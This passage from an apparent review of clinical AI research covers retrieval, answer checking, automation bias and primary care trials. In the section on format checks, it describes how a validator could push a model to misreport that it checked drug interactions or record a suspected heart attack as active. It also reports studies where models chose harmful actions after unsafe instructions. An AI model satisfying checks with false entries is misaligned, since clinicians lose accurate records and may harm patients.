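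The researchers also used 2,019 real consultations with hospital dermatologists. Privacy rules excluded the commercial models from this test. Llama-3.1-8B's first suggested diagnosis matched a documented one in 44.2 percent of cases without retrieval, 52.4 percent with ordinary retrieval and 54.7 percent with the repairs. Dermatologists who didn't know which version they were rating reviewed 40 cases. They found an appropriate diagnosis among the first three suggestions in 72.5 percent of cases without retrieval and 85 percent with the repairs, but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance. All three versions missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

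Neither weak step became reliable. In a sample of the clinical cases, 36 percent of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited were still irrelevant. Query rewriting also misdirects the search when the draft is wrong. In one child's case, the draft listed parvovirus B19 infection as the likely diagnosis, so the search targeted that disease and returned nothing on the correct one, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. A doctor reading the answer would find citations that match a mistaken diagnosis.

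### Why stronger models gain less

A strong model has few errors for retrieval to correct and many correct answers for it to spoil. Let p be the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own, r the share of its errors that retrieval corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that retrieval spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × r − p × s

The same search can help one model and harm another. Suppose retrieval corrects 20 percent of a model's wrong answers and makes 5 percent of its correct answers wrong. A model that answers 55 percent of questions correctly without retrieval would gain 6.25 points (9 minus 2.75), whereas one that answers 85 percent correctly would lose 1.25 points (3 minus 4.25). These rates are invented, and real rates would differ between models.

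Kim and colleagues add that strong models have already learned most of what common medical collections contain. The remaining gaps are probably narrow points, which are harder to find. Their training data might also have included the public test questions, which would raise the models' scores without retrieval. The researchers looked for signs of memorization, and excluding the few suspect questions made no material difference.

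Retrieval can fail to help even a model with plenty of room to improve. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested models on finding medication problems in 16 clinical specialties. Retrieval improved the accuracy of every model except the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 51 to 49 percent. Presumably the retrieved passages did not supply what that model lacked.

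### Questions on which retrieval should still help

Like knowledge graphs, retrieval helps most when it supplies facts that the model didn't learn in training, such as whether a particular patient takes warfarin. Kim and colleagues list recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and the patient's record as sources of such facts, and note that public tests rarely cover any of them. Their results for GPT-5.4 therefore don't show that a hospital using it can do without retrieval.

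*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on questions about unusual cases that guidelines don't cover. Even leading models struggled without retrieval. Giving them published reports of similar cases improved the results, mainly for models that can process long prompts. Finding the right report was difficult, but GPT-5.2 with five retrieved reports did better than specialized medical models that were given the correct report directly.

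Retrieval also helps in narrow specialties. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Clinical Decision Support in Gait Analysis* (2026), GPT-5 explained measurements of how patients walked after an ankle fracture. Experts rated its explanations between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 without retrieval. Retrieval improved the ratings for completeness and clinical benefit, although the sample was small.

Retrieval seems to help less with older guidelines. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on a 2021 American guideline on preventing infections of the heart lining. Retrieval produced no statistically significant gain, and the differences between models were large. Many of the models had probably learned the guideline's contents in training.

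A guideline can also lack the information needed to answer a question. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, retrieval from HIV guidelines slightly lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B. The models sometimes declined to answer because the excerpts lacked the information, even on basic points such as which cells HIV infects. After the researchers excluded questions for which a model had reported missing information, retrieval improved Llama-3.1-8B's answers to complex questions but still worsened its answers to simple ones. Skipping retrieval for simple questions might avoid that loss, but developers would first need a reliable way to identify those questions.

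### Reconciling these results with an average benefit

A 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* pooled studies that compared language models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks, and found that retrieval helps on average. The combined odds ratio was 1.35 (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Odds are successes divided by failures, so a model that is right 60 percent of the time has odds of 1.5. Multiplying these by 1.35 gives odds of about 2.03, or 67 percent accuracy.

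Odds ratios calculated from Kim and colleagues' results for ordinary retrieval fall on both sides of that average:

| Model and outcome | Without retrieval | With ordinary retrieval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first diagnosis correct in dermatology records | 44.2% | 52.4% | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o, correct choice on 308 exam questions | 71.1% | 70.5% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, answers with no false statement | 68.0% | 62.0% | 0.77 |
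| GPT-5.4, correct choice on clinical cases | 85.4% | 80.4% | 0.70 |

The first row is close to the pooled result, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. One difference between them is the models they cover. *Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024), a systematic review, found that earlier studies mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 2025 meta-analysis could not include GPT-5.4. Weaker models make more errors for retrieval to correct, so an average over them is a poor guide to how much retrieval would help a hospital that buys a current model.

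The measured effect of retrieval also depends on the outcome chosen. In the two GPT-4o rows, the model and search method are the same, but the exam score hardly changed while the share of error-free answers fell. A figure that pools different outcomes can't show whether retrieval improved one and worsened another.

The choice of test questions can also favor retrieval. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), the first systematic test of the method in medicine, reported gains of up to 18 percent. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52 to 66 percent, but the benchmark's developers warn that they knew what the questions were about and could choose documents to answer them. A hospital that knows what its doctors will ask can choose from its own protocols in a similar way, but it can't expect the same gain on questions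 it did not foresee.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, another meta-analysis, found that systems with added tools or training named the correct disease first in an average of 52.5 percent of cases, compared with 35.4 percent for models on their own. This gap can't isolate the effect of retrieval because the first group pooled retrieval systems with agents and fine-tuned models, and the two groups included different studies and test sets.

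Kim and colleagues recommend that developers test each system with and without retrieval on data that represent its intended use, and repeat the test whenever the model, search method or documents change. Otherwise, a hospital that replaces a weak model with a strong one could keep using retrieval after it has begun to make the system less accurate.

### Evidence from similar patients

Some systems, such as Garza and colleagues' prescribing tool, retrieve the records of earlier patients instead of guidelines. In their example, the tool recommends acetaminophen for a 65-year-old with arthritis and back pain, at the same dose two similar patients received. Such records show what a doctor prescribed, but not whether it would be safe for someone else. For example, the patients most similar to the one in the emergency note may have had chest pain and received a second anticlotting drug without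 being on warfarin.

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) measured this danger with chest X-rays. For each of 100 X-ray studies, software found the three most similar studies in a pool of 400 from other patients. A model then wrote a report using the new image and the reports from those three studies. Twenty-eight of the 100 studies showed no disease, and for 24 of these the software retrieved at least one report that described a disease. The image embeddings mainly reflected anatomy and how the X-ray was taken, so a healthy chest could have an embedding very similar to that of a diseased one.

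Retrieval raised the model's F1 for identifying findings from 20 to 40 percent. But with retrieval, 76 percent of its reports contained a finding that appeared in a retrieved report and not in the radiologist's report on the patient, compared with the 18 percent expected by coincidence. The model often copied whole phrases, including details that belonged to another patient, such as a catheter or a missing breast.

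Accepting only very similar images would not have solved the problem of false findings, because the best match had an average similarity of 0.944 in studies where retrieval introduced one and 0.941 where it did not. Idoko and colleagues then simulated a filter that kept a report only if its disease labels sufficiently matched those of the new image. The filter removed 61 percent of the unsupported findings from the retrieved material without losing any useful coverage, and it blocked reports of disease for all 28 normal studies. However, the simulation took the new image's labels from the radiologist's report, which a working system would not have.

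The model was LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose system that missed most findings with or without retrieval, so the error rates may not apply to current radiology software. The small pool probably also made good matches harder to find, but a hospital with only a few hundred earlier reports would have the same difficulty.

For written records, diagnosis codes could provide the labels for such a filter, which would then depend on their accuracy. If the heart attack code I21.9 remained in a patient's record after doctors had ruled out a heart attack, the software would select patients who did have heart attacks and present their treatment as relevant.

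## Checking an answer before anyone uses it

Retrieval leaves errors in a model's answers and can add new ones, so some developers run checks before a clinician sees the text. Suppose a model reads the invented emergency note ("72-year-old on warfarin. Chest pain. r/o MI. MCV 104") and drafts this:

> Diagnosis: myocardial infarction (SNOMED CT 22298007). Clinical status: suspected. The MCV of 104 shows that the warfarin dose is too high (source A). Give a second anticlotting drug at full dose (source B).

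Source A is a textbook passage on the causes of enlarged red cells. Source B is a guideline passage that recommends the drug for heart attacks. Four checks each catch a different fault:

| Check | What a pass means | Fault caught in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Code lookup | The code exists and is active | SNOMED CT has no code 22298007 |
| Format check | Other software can read the record | "Suspected" is not a permitted clinical status |
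| Citation check | The cited passage supports the statement | Source A does not mention warfarin |
| Comparison with the patient's record | The statement fits this patient | Nobody has confirmed a heart attack, and the patient already takes warfarin |

Passing one check is weak evidence that an answer will pass the next. The draft would pass the lookup if its code were corrected to 22298006, and its advice about the second drug already passes the citation check.

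All four checks miss an omission: the draft never tells the doctor to measure how strongly the warfarin is acting.

### Code lookup and data format

To look up a code, software sends it and the SNOMED CT release version to a terminology server, which reports whether the code exists and is active. This catches retired codes and invented codes that have a correct check digit. If the software also sends the name the model wrote beside the code, the server can report a mismatch, which exposes some codes that are valid but wrong.

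FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, can narrow the choice further by letting developers limit a field to a particular set of codes. *Infherno* (Frei, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "body site" field that accepts only SNOMED CT concepts for body structures. That field would reject the code for a heart attack, even though the code is real.

Infherno is an agent that turns clinical notes into FHIR records. It can search a terminology server, and it builds each record with software that reports structural errors. On ten English hospital documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct codes for all 104 medications it recorded. GPT-5, with the same access to the server, recorded 69 medications and gave codes for 63 of them, and 42 of those codes were correct.

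The records were also incomplete, and a record can be valid FHIR even with medications missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 60 percent of the medications in the answer key and GPT-5 found 40 percent. Many of the missed drugs appeared outside the discharge medication list, where it was unclear whether the patient should still take them.

When a format check fails, software can return the error to the model to fix. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested this with three small open models on 320 invented clinical scenarios. A validator compared each field with fixed rules, and the model had up to three attempts to fix any errors. The share of outputs that met every rule rose from 89.0 to 99.0 percent. Most errors broke a convention, such as writing "BD" for "twice a day" where American systems expect "BID".

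Shen's validator checked only the format of each code, so a code that passed could still be nonexistent or clinically wrong. Shen did not assess whether the diagnoses or treatments were right.

Format rules can lead a model to make a false statement. Shen's format had fields for whether the model had checked for allergies and drug interactions, and the validator treated "false" as an error. If the model hadn't checked interactions for a patient on warfarin and correctly entered "false", it would receive an error message and a request to correct the entry. The draft has a similar problem. FHIR's clinical status field accepts "active" but not "suspected", so the model could satisfy the validator by writing "active", which would record a current heart attack. The uncertainty belongs in the separate verification status field.

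### Whether citations support the statements

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Software can answer the first by looking up the article's identifier, but answering the other two requires reading the source.

The best-known measurement of how well sources support models' medical answers comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They used their program, SourceCheckup, to examine 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported.

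Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave three models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all of the papers they cited existed. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4 percent fully supported the statement they were cited for, 46.7 percent supported part of it and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge, Claude Opus, put the last figure at 10.6 percent. Questions without known answers are a hard test, so citations for routine clinical questions may be better.

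Many statements are only partly supported, so the score depends heavily on how partial support is counted. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) proposes a strict rate, which counts only full support, and a lenient rate, which also counts partial support. For the OpenBioRQ figures, the strict rate would be 37 percent and the lenient rate 84 percent. A vendor could quote either one as the share of "supported" statements.

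When answers must quote their sources word for word, ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear in the source. That search doesn't establish whether the quotation supports the claim. In a test of *Evidotes* (2026), a tool that attaches quotations to health claims, 96.7 percent of the quotations matched their sources exactly or closely. A doctor then reviewed 50 claims with faithful quotations and found that 43 were each directly supported by an individual quoted source. Five of the other seven combined information from several sources.

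*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study that helps explain the gap. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that uses retrieval and found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement had come from the cited passage.

### Splitting an answer into single claims

A sentence can be partly true, so many checkers first split the answer into single claims. The draft's sentence about the MCV contains at least two claims, that this patient's MCV is 104 and that a high MCV means too much warfarin. The note confirms the first, but the second is a general medical statement and is false. A search then fetches passages for each claim, and a model labels the claim as supported, refuted or impossible to verify. The system rewrites the refuted claims and checks them again.

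Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested this method on cancer and neurology questions. They had first posted the work in 2025. GPT-4o wrote each answer using retrieved guideline passages and split it into a median of seven claims. For each claim, the software fetched seven new passages, and GPT-4o labeled the claim true or false. It made up to three attempts to correct the false ones. Medically trained reviewers judged the results:

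| Percent | Prostate cancer, used for tuning (50 questions) | Prostate and breast cancer (60) | Real tumor board cases (40) | Neurology (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that the checker flagged | 78 | 47 | 46 | 52 |
| Flagged claims that were wrong | 66 | 100 | 85 | 86 |
| Hallucinations that it flagged | 50 | 38 | 25 | 0 |
| Answers improved | 20 | 10 | 50 | 7.7 |
| Answers made worse | 8 | 0 | 7.5 | 3 |

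Outside the tuning set, the checker missed about half of the wrong claims. The hallucination detection rate of up to 80 percent in the paper's abstract comes from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. All the hallucination detection rates are based on very few cases. In the second column, about 2 percent of the 404 claims were hallucinations, or roughly eight, so a detection rate of 38 percent means the checker caught about three.

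The improvement was largest on the tumor board cases, which were real patients whose treatment a group of specialists had discussed. This is encouraging because those cases most resemble clinical work. But only one scientist, working under supervision, rated the answers for those cases. Four blinded physicians rated the answers to the 60 test questions, and only 10 percent of those answers improved.

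Some of the benefit may come from giving the model another attempt. Vladika and colleagues compared their claim-checking method with one in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer without a claim-by-claim search. On an automatically scored test of guideline knowledge, GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 28.3 points with self-criticism and to 26.5 with claim checking. Claim checking was clearly better for a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and the two methods did about equally well for recent Gemini models. Claim checking also shows the clinician a guideline passage for each claim, but it uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone.

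The method's reliability depends on the model that judges the claims. On *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese collection of medical claims with evidence, people labeled 88.9 percent of the claims correctly and GPT-4o labeled 67.5 percent correctly. GPT-4o's F1 was 83 percent for supported claims but only 45 percent for refuted claims, which are the most important ones to find in a safety check.

### An audit of a checker on European cardiology guidelines

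Most studies of claim checking count every flagged claim as an error. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked the flags by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They wrote 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. One hundred questions described patients, based on 89 published cases, and 60 asked for facts such as thresholds. An internist reviewed all the questions.

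GPT-5.4 answered from memory, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with five guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times. Four ways of searching the guidelines, each run three times, produced 1,920 final answers.

In the first round, the checker flagged 606 claims:

| What the audit found | Flagged claims | Share |
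|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The checker flagged about twice as many hallucinations as there were. The best search method, which looked only in the relevant guideline and section, raised the share of flags that were real errors to only 51 percent.

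The researchers reduced the 284 claims to 59 distinct errors, because many claims repeated the same mistake. Twenty-five were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold or dose. Fourteen misstated the logic or strength of a recommendation, for example by writing "is recommended" where the guideline had "should be considered". Eight gave the wrong grade of recommendation or evidence, six applied a rule to the wrong patients, and six cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain. Most of the errors were therefore close to the truth and hard for a busy doctor to notice.

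A single run flagged only 36 to 41 percent of these 59 errors, while three runs together flagged 71 to 80 percent. The single-run figure may somewhat understate the checker's performance, because each run began with a newly written answer that may not have contained every error. But the list includes only errors that the system flagged at least once, so it leaves out any that the system always missed.

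Correction also introduced errors. The checker had wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong. Of the claims still flagged in the final answers, 49 were actually wrong, and correction had introduced 17 of those errors.

Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7 percent), and describe this as a roughly tenfold reduction. But they compare 284 claims with errors at the start to 32 answers with errors at the end. The number of claims with errors fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

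The 1.7 percent also leaves out errors the checker accepted. To estimate these, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. Two of the five gave the same wrong heart rate threshold, 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. That is nearly one wrong claim for every four answers, although rewriting may have removed some. The sample was small, and the margin of error runs from about one wrong claim for every 20 answers to one for every two.

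A second checker can help identify which accepted claims may be wrong. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims. The internist found three of those 11 wrong, compared with two of 89 undisputed claims, so a hospital could send disputed claims to a doctor first. These figures all depend on one internist, a coauthor of the study, who also confirmed the list of errors.

### Whether the statement fits the patient

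A guideline contains no facts about an individual patient, so Masimov and colleagues' system labels claims about the patient in a case description as impossible to verify and doesn't correct them. It would leave a false claim such as "this patient has had a heart attack" in the answer. Vladika and colleagues' system also compares claims with the text of the question, so it could catch that error if the question included the note. It could not catch a conflict with a drug listed elsewhere in the patient's record.

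Reading the whole record is harder than checking a short note. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) put 962 questions about discharge summaries to BioMistral-7B. It answered 74 percent correctly when the patient had one summary, 62 percent with two and 39 percent with three. Typical errors they list include reporting a suspected diagnosis as the final one, confusing one hospital stay with another, and leaving warfarin out of a medication list.

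GPT-4o classified the 348 wrong answers and found incomplete reasoning in 82 percent but invented sources in only 5 percent. A citation check would therefore have missed most of the wrong answers. Three of the five small open models tested became more accurate when asked to find and correct their own errors.

Conventional software can do part of this check more reliably. If the medication list is complete and its codes are current, an interaction alert would flag a second anticlotting drug for a patient on warfarin, even if the model gave persuasive reasons for recommending it. Such software can't determine whether a heart attack is confirmed or only suspected.

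### Why error counts need severity grades

The nonexistent code in the draft might delay a record, but the second anticlotting drug could cause a fatal bleed. A simple error count gives both errors equal weight. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models without search tools 100 orthodontics questions each. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8 percent) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0 percent) contained one that could change a patient's treatment.

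Most of the rest were citation problems. In 78 answers, the only fault was a citation that the software could not check because a database request had failed. Grading the errors also narrowed the gap between models. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100 percent for Llama 3.3, which gave more than three times as many citations per answer. The share with errors that could affect treatment ranged only from 10 to 16 percent.

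The 13 percent is not an estimate for everyday use, because 60 of the 65 consequential answers were responses to the 45 questions that mentioned something nonexistent, such as an invented treatment protocol. On the other questions, the rate was 1.8 percent. The scoring rules partly produced this contrast, because an answer could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained a fabrication. Allaf and Ozcan also set the severity grades themselves, and other orthodontists might set them differently.

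Average harm scores can hide rare but serious errors. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared models' and physicians' ward round records for patients with acute poisoning. Average harm was low for both, but 3.1 percent of DeepSeek's records and 2 percent of ChatGPT's had a high potential for harm, compared with 0.8 percent of the physicians'. The errors included leaving out critical examination findings and recommending too little nursing care for critically ill patients.

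Counting only severe errors gives a more useful warning. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that researchers tested 31 models on 100 real primary care consultations. They found that the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40.

Developers can also use severity grades while building a system. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) combines a classification of errors in medical summaries with repeated comparisons between software versions and an assessment of possible harm. A new prompt that halves small wording errors but leads to one more omitted drug allergy would then count as worse than the old one.

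### Short safety reminders

A simpler safeguard is to add a safety reminder to the prompt. In an experiment led by Mount Sinai, 20 open models had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions after receiving an unsafe instruction. Some prompts included a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminders cut harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent overall and helped 19 of the 20 models.

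The more than 10 million outputs came from only 601 cases, 501 of which were variations on 50 templates. The cases were multiple choice, so the model always had a safe option to choose. An earlier Mount Sinai study, described in Medical Economics (2025), tested six models on cases containing invented medical details. Warnings in the prompt reduced errors there too, but did not eliminate them.

A reminder changes how often a model makes a harmful choice, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is safe. With reminders, the models still chose a harmful action about one time in ten. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4 percent of the groups, and some of the other groups included both safe and harmful answers. A hospital that tests each case once could therefore approve a model that gives a dangerous answer the next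 time.

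## Clinicians making decisions with the output

A correct answer improves care only if it changes what a clinician does. Suppose an assistant reads the invented emergency note and warns that a second anticlotting drug could cause a serious bleed because the patient takes warfarin. The warning does not help if the doctor never opens the assistant, or dismisses the warning along with several trivial ones. The assistant may also overlook that another patient takes warfarin, and a doctor who would otherwise have remembered it may follow the bad advice.

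A simple formula combines these possibilities. Let p be the share of decisions that clinicians get right on their own, a the share that the assistant gets right, and c the share for which they consult it. Let f be how often a clinician who is wrong accepts correct advice, and w how often a clinician who is right accepts wrong advice. If the clinician and the assistant make their mistakes independently, accuracy changes by

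c × [(1 − p) × a × f − p × (1 − a) × w]

Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians are right 70 percent of the time and the assistant 90 percent. The clinicians consult it for 60 percent of decisions, accept its correct advice half the time and accept its wrong advice 40 percent of the time. Their accuracy then rises by only 6.4 points. Improving the assistant to 95 percent would add another 1.3 points. Persuading clinicians to accept correct advice 75 percent of the time, with the assistant still at 90 percent, would add about 4 points, unless it also made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Several trials have measured some of these rates.

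### Trials of diagnostic reasoning

Goh and colleagues published the best-known early trial in 2024. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

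Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it had access to better answers than they gave. The gap may overstate the model's advantage in practice, because the scoring rewarded complete written reasoning, which language models produce easily, and the cases came with the relevant facts already collected.

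GPT-4 is now obsolete, and later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a second randomized trial of GPT-4, which gave physicians information in stages, found a modest improvement. Other studies suggest larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or the software is part of a shared diagnostic process. The copilot study tested spoken suggestions during simulated consultations and found signs that physicians relied on them too much.

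### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of automation bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

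About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores, so the course evidently did not fully protect them. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group, or whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because no group worked without AI.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in an experiment with 223 health professionals, correct advice greatly increased the chance of a correct decision, whereas wrong advice made accuracy lower than it was with no advice.

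*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists that shows the size of the effect most clearly. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
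|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No language model was involved, and the error rate was artificially high. But the mistakes resemble valid codes that are wrong for the case, because each wrong suggestion was a real category applied to the wrong image. Even very experienced radiologists, who could see the image, chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

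*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to check. Explanations do not reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A SNOMED CT code or a guideline citation could have the same effect, because it makes an answer look already verified.

Overreliance may also occur in ordinary hospital work. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. Residents edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more errors in the AI versions. Becker's Hospital Review summarizes the results in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

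*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* presents contrary evidence from a randomized trial in which some specialists received input from a chatbot called PreA. A program used to distinguish their clinical notes from those of specialists who had not received the input did little better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output.

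The notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had usually suggested what they would have written anyway. The comparison does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Penda Health's assistant in Kenya

The most extensive evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its assistant, AI Consult.

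In the first version of the tool, from February 2024, clinical officers had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding, and found none unsafe. But officers used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits, and in many cases did not act on correct advice.

The second version runs automatically whenever the officer finishes a section of the record. GPT-4o reviews the entries and returns a color. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the officer may open, and red shows a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

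Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. Penda also adjusted the threshold for a red warning. Early versions gave too many warnings about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the one for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

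Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians looked for errors in the written records:

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Together, the two columns imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. Most of these errors remained with the tool.

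These reviewers saw only what the officers wrote down, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

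*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by a more independent team. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre calls it one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The team randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

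Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The interval is compatible with a modest benefit or with none. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a smaller improvement.

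The officers' notes did improve. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with AI. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the notes may partly reflect what GPT-4o wrote rather than what the officers thought or did.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Since officers fully followed only 195 warnings, at least 521 of those cases involved advice that was not fully followed. Officers therefore failed to use good advice much more often than they received unsafe advice. Forcing them to comply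 would reduce those failures but make the 42 poor warnings more dangerous.

Average results can hide important benefits to individual patients. A Penda clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool's help. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The benefit of finding such a defect early might not appear within 14 days. Deaths and hospital admissions are also too rare to compare in a trial of this size. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

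### No trial isolates the effect of terminology grounding

None of these trials shows whether grounding a model in SNOMED CT, ICD or UMLS helps patients. The Penda trial compared officers with and without an assistant, AI Consult. The assistant's prompt contained a summary of clinical guidelines, so any benefit could have come from the model, the guidelines, the automatic warnings or all of them. The Pakistani trial compared correct with incorrect advice, and Goh and colleagues' trial compared physicians with and without access to a chatbot.

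A trial of terminology grounding would have to give both groups the same model, documents and screen, but turn on the terminology lookup for only one group. Clinicians in both groups would already have a capable assistant, so the difference in patient outcomes would probably be small. Under the assumptions Agweyu and colleagues used to plan their trial, a study would need more than 200,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.8 percent.

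Researchers could run a much smaller trial by measuring something that codes affect more directly, such as how often clinicians prescribe a drug that conflicts with an illness or medicine already in the patient's record. This would test whether the terminology changes decisions, but it would not prove that patients live longer.

### A hospital assistant in Brussels

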